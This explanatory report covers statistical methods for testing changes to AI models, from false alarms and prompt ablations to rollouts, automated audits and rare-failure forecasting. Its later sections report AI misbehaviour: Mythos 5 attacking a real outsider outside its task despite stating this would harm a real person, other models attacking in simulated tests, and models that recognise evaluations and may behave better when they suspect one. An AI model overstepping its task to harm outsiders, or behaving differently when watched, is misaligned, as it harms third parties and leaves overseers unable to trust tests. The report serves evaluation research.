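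Running many tests creates false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter standard for each test can bring the overall rate back to 5%, but then detecting the drop from 80% to 77% takes about 5,600 tasks per version. Trying to save effort by checking after every batch and stopping once the difference looks significant also raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

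### Testing a prompt line by line

Ablations use the same kind of comparison to find a cause. For a system prompt of 20 lines, a developer can remove each line in turn and compare the result with the full prompt. Testing each of the 21 versions on 2,900 tasks takes about 61,000 runs. Removing each of the 190 pairs of lines would take another 551,000 runs, and testing all of the roughly one million combinations of lines would take about three billion.

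Developers can learn more from each run by including or omitting every line at random. Each line is then present in about half of the runs, so 5,900 runs can measure the average effects of all 20 lines about as precisely as the separate comparisons would. To measure an interaction between two lines, the developer has to compare four groups of runs (with both lines, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither), which takes about four times as many runs for an effect of the same size. An interaction a third as large as the separate effects, which *PRISM* found to be typical for its judge models, takes 36 times as many, or about 210,000.

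Random omission also has a drawback, since a prompt missing half its lines may produce quite different behaviour from the full prompt that users get. A line's average effect across random prompts may therefore differ from its effect in the full one. Removing one line at a time from the full prompt avoids this problem, so a developer could reasonably start there and try random combinations if those tests find nothing.

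### Regression suites and gradual rollouts

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after every change. It is good at catching known faults that return, and developers can add a test when they find a new fault, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. But it can't catch behaviour that nobody has written a test for, such as mentioning goblins. It also can't catch a fault that needs conditions the suite does not include. Claude Code's forgetfulness began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a suite of fresh conversations would never have triggered it.

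A test suite may also become less informative as developers use it. Ulurmak and Kurban connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If developers adjust a model until it passes certain tests, the model may improve more on those tests than on the behaviour the tests are supposed to represent.

In a gradual rollout, a developer releases the new version to a small, random share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. The inputs are real, and random selection helps separate the effect of the change from anything else happening at the time. But the rollout may be too small to reveal a rare failure. If a product has 100 million uses a day, giving the new version to 1% of users for a day covers about a million uses. A failure that affects one use in 10,000 would happen about 100 times, but if only one affected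 user in 100 complains, the developer would receive only about one complaint. A failure that affects one use in ten million has about a 90% chance of not happening before the full release.

The measurements a developer takes during a rollout matter as much as the rollout's size. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in its trial even though it made the model flatter users. A short rollout can also miss a habit that develops slowly, such as the goblin habit, which developed over several models.

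### Automated searches for odd behaviour

Automated searches test models in situations that no user has yet reported. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model starts from a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results when the tested model calls a tool. Another model then scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour. Bloom, also from Anthropic, starts from one named behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour appears.

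Such searches can find faults that a fixed suite would miss, and they give developers a transcript to study. But the number of faults found doesn't reliably show how often users will encounter them, as with Murray and colleagues' search tool. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 automated audit sessions. If 2,600 randomly chosen conversations contained no instance of some behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't apply to audit sessions because the auditor designs the scenarios, which may include many unlikely situations and leave out some ordinary ones.

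The auditor may also have blind spots. In Anthropic's audit, other Claude models scored the results, and models from one developer could overlook the same things. The auditor also responds to what the tested model writes, so two versions that start from the same scenario can soon be in different conversations. This makes comparing them noisier than if they were given identical tasks.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

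A test may contain a thousand queries, while the finished product receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to include. They measured how probable an unwanted answer was for each query, as well as whether one occurred. Even if no query in a test produces a bad answer, some will have been more likely to produce one than others.

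They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they expect

−ln Q(n) ≈ C / n^k

They fit C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, which is 2 in the invented example below.

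| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer with 1,000 test queries could estimate the first two rows and forecast the others. Measuring a probability of 1 in 100 million by sampling answers would be impractical, so Jones and colleagues mostly chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities.

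They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a risky model look safe. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

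Another experiment varied the instructions given to one model. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking power. They used results from a smaller set of prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad option under any prompt in a larger set. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the smaller set had made the bad option more likely than not.

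These forecasts assume that the test queries are of the same kind as the real ones. They can also vary a lot with the choice of test queries, because they depend on only ten of those queries. The fitted numbers describe one version of a model, so a developer would need new measurements after a change.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is estimating the probability of a harmful answer to one particular query. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The researchers therefore use activation steering to make a less safe copy of the model, sample answers y from the copy, and correct for the difference:

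p ≈ average of [H(y) × P(original gives y) / P(copy gives y)]

H(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of those harmful answers. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, and use the method to measure how sensitive models are to small input changes. If a new wording raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an ordinary test with 500 samples would usually miss the increase. However, the estimate could be too low if the original model fails in ways that the steered copy rarely does.

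### A change that should have mattered

Testing can also show that a change does much less than expected. During the AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person who was not involved in the exercise, while describing the target as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. If the model attacked because it mistook the target for a simulated one, correcting that mistake should have stopped the attack.

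In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the target.

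After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet the attack rate did not fall, and the model attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but the prohibition clearly reduced attacks by a large amount, while the information about the target did not.

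A developer who had read the model's reasoning and corrected its mistake would therefore have fixed the wrong thing. Asking the model would not have helped either, because it answered correctly and still attacked. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the mismatch between answer and action depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

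Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the target was real, every clearly invalid argument they found in its answers favoured the view that the target was simulated. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

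They also used AISI's version of Petri to check whether the incident was a one-off. Eight models attempted simulated cybersecurity tasks based on 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each model carried an attack on an outsider through to the final stage.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
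| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Two models scored zero, apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might well attack if a change to its tools or harness removed them.

### When a model suspects a test

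The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from this suspicion, known as evaluation awareness. Much of the effect of awareness would cancel out in a comparison if it affected both versions equally, but here awareness differed between them.

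Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to attack. Even if the setting was simulated, Astra's attacks were outside the task it had been given.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) also reported this finding.

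Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of runs. Out of 1,000 clean runs, only 40 provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs, but about 7% for 40. The real problem may be much smaller, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

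Anthropic has tried to measure how often evaluation awareness affects what a model does. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools had linked awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A developer needs to know both to correct the test results.

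Anthropic had tried a more direct measurement with Claude Opus 4.8. According to the model's system card, researchers suppressed the activations that represented being in a test. The model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, deceive without being asked to, give unfaithful accounts of its reasoning, and leave out important information. Anthropic interprets this to mean that awareness of being tested may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. If so, ordinary tests make Opus 4.8 look somewhat better than it is.

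As a control, the researchers also suppressed patterns of activations that had no particular meaning, and one of these reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much as the meaningful ones did. Some of the changes in behaviour may therefore have come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of what the suppressed patterns represented. Comparing the changes with those from suppressing many meaningless patterns at similar strength would help to show whether the patterns' meaning mattered.

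Testers outside the company usually can't run such experiments, because the experiments require access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI developers, argues that external evaluators need this access to deal with a model's awareness of being tested when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Without access, they may have no way to tell whether a change made a model safer or only better at recognising their tests.
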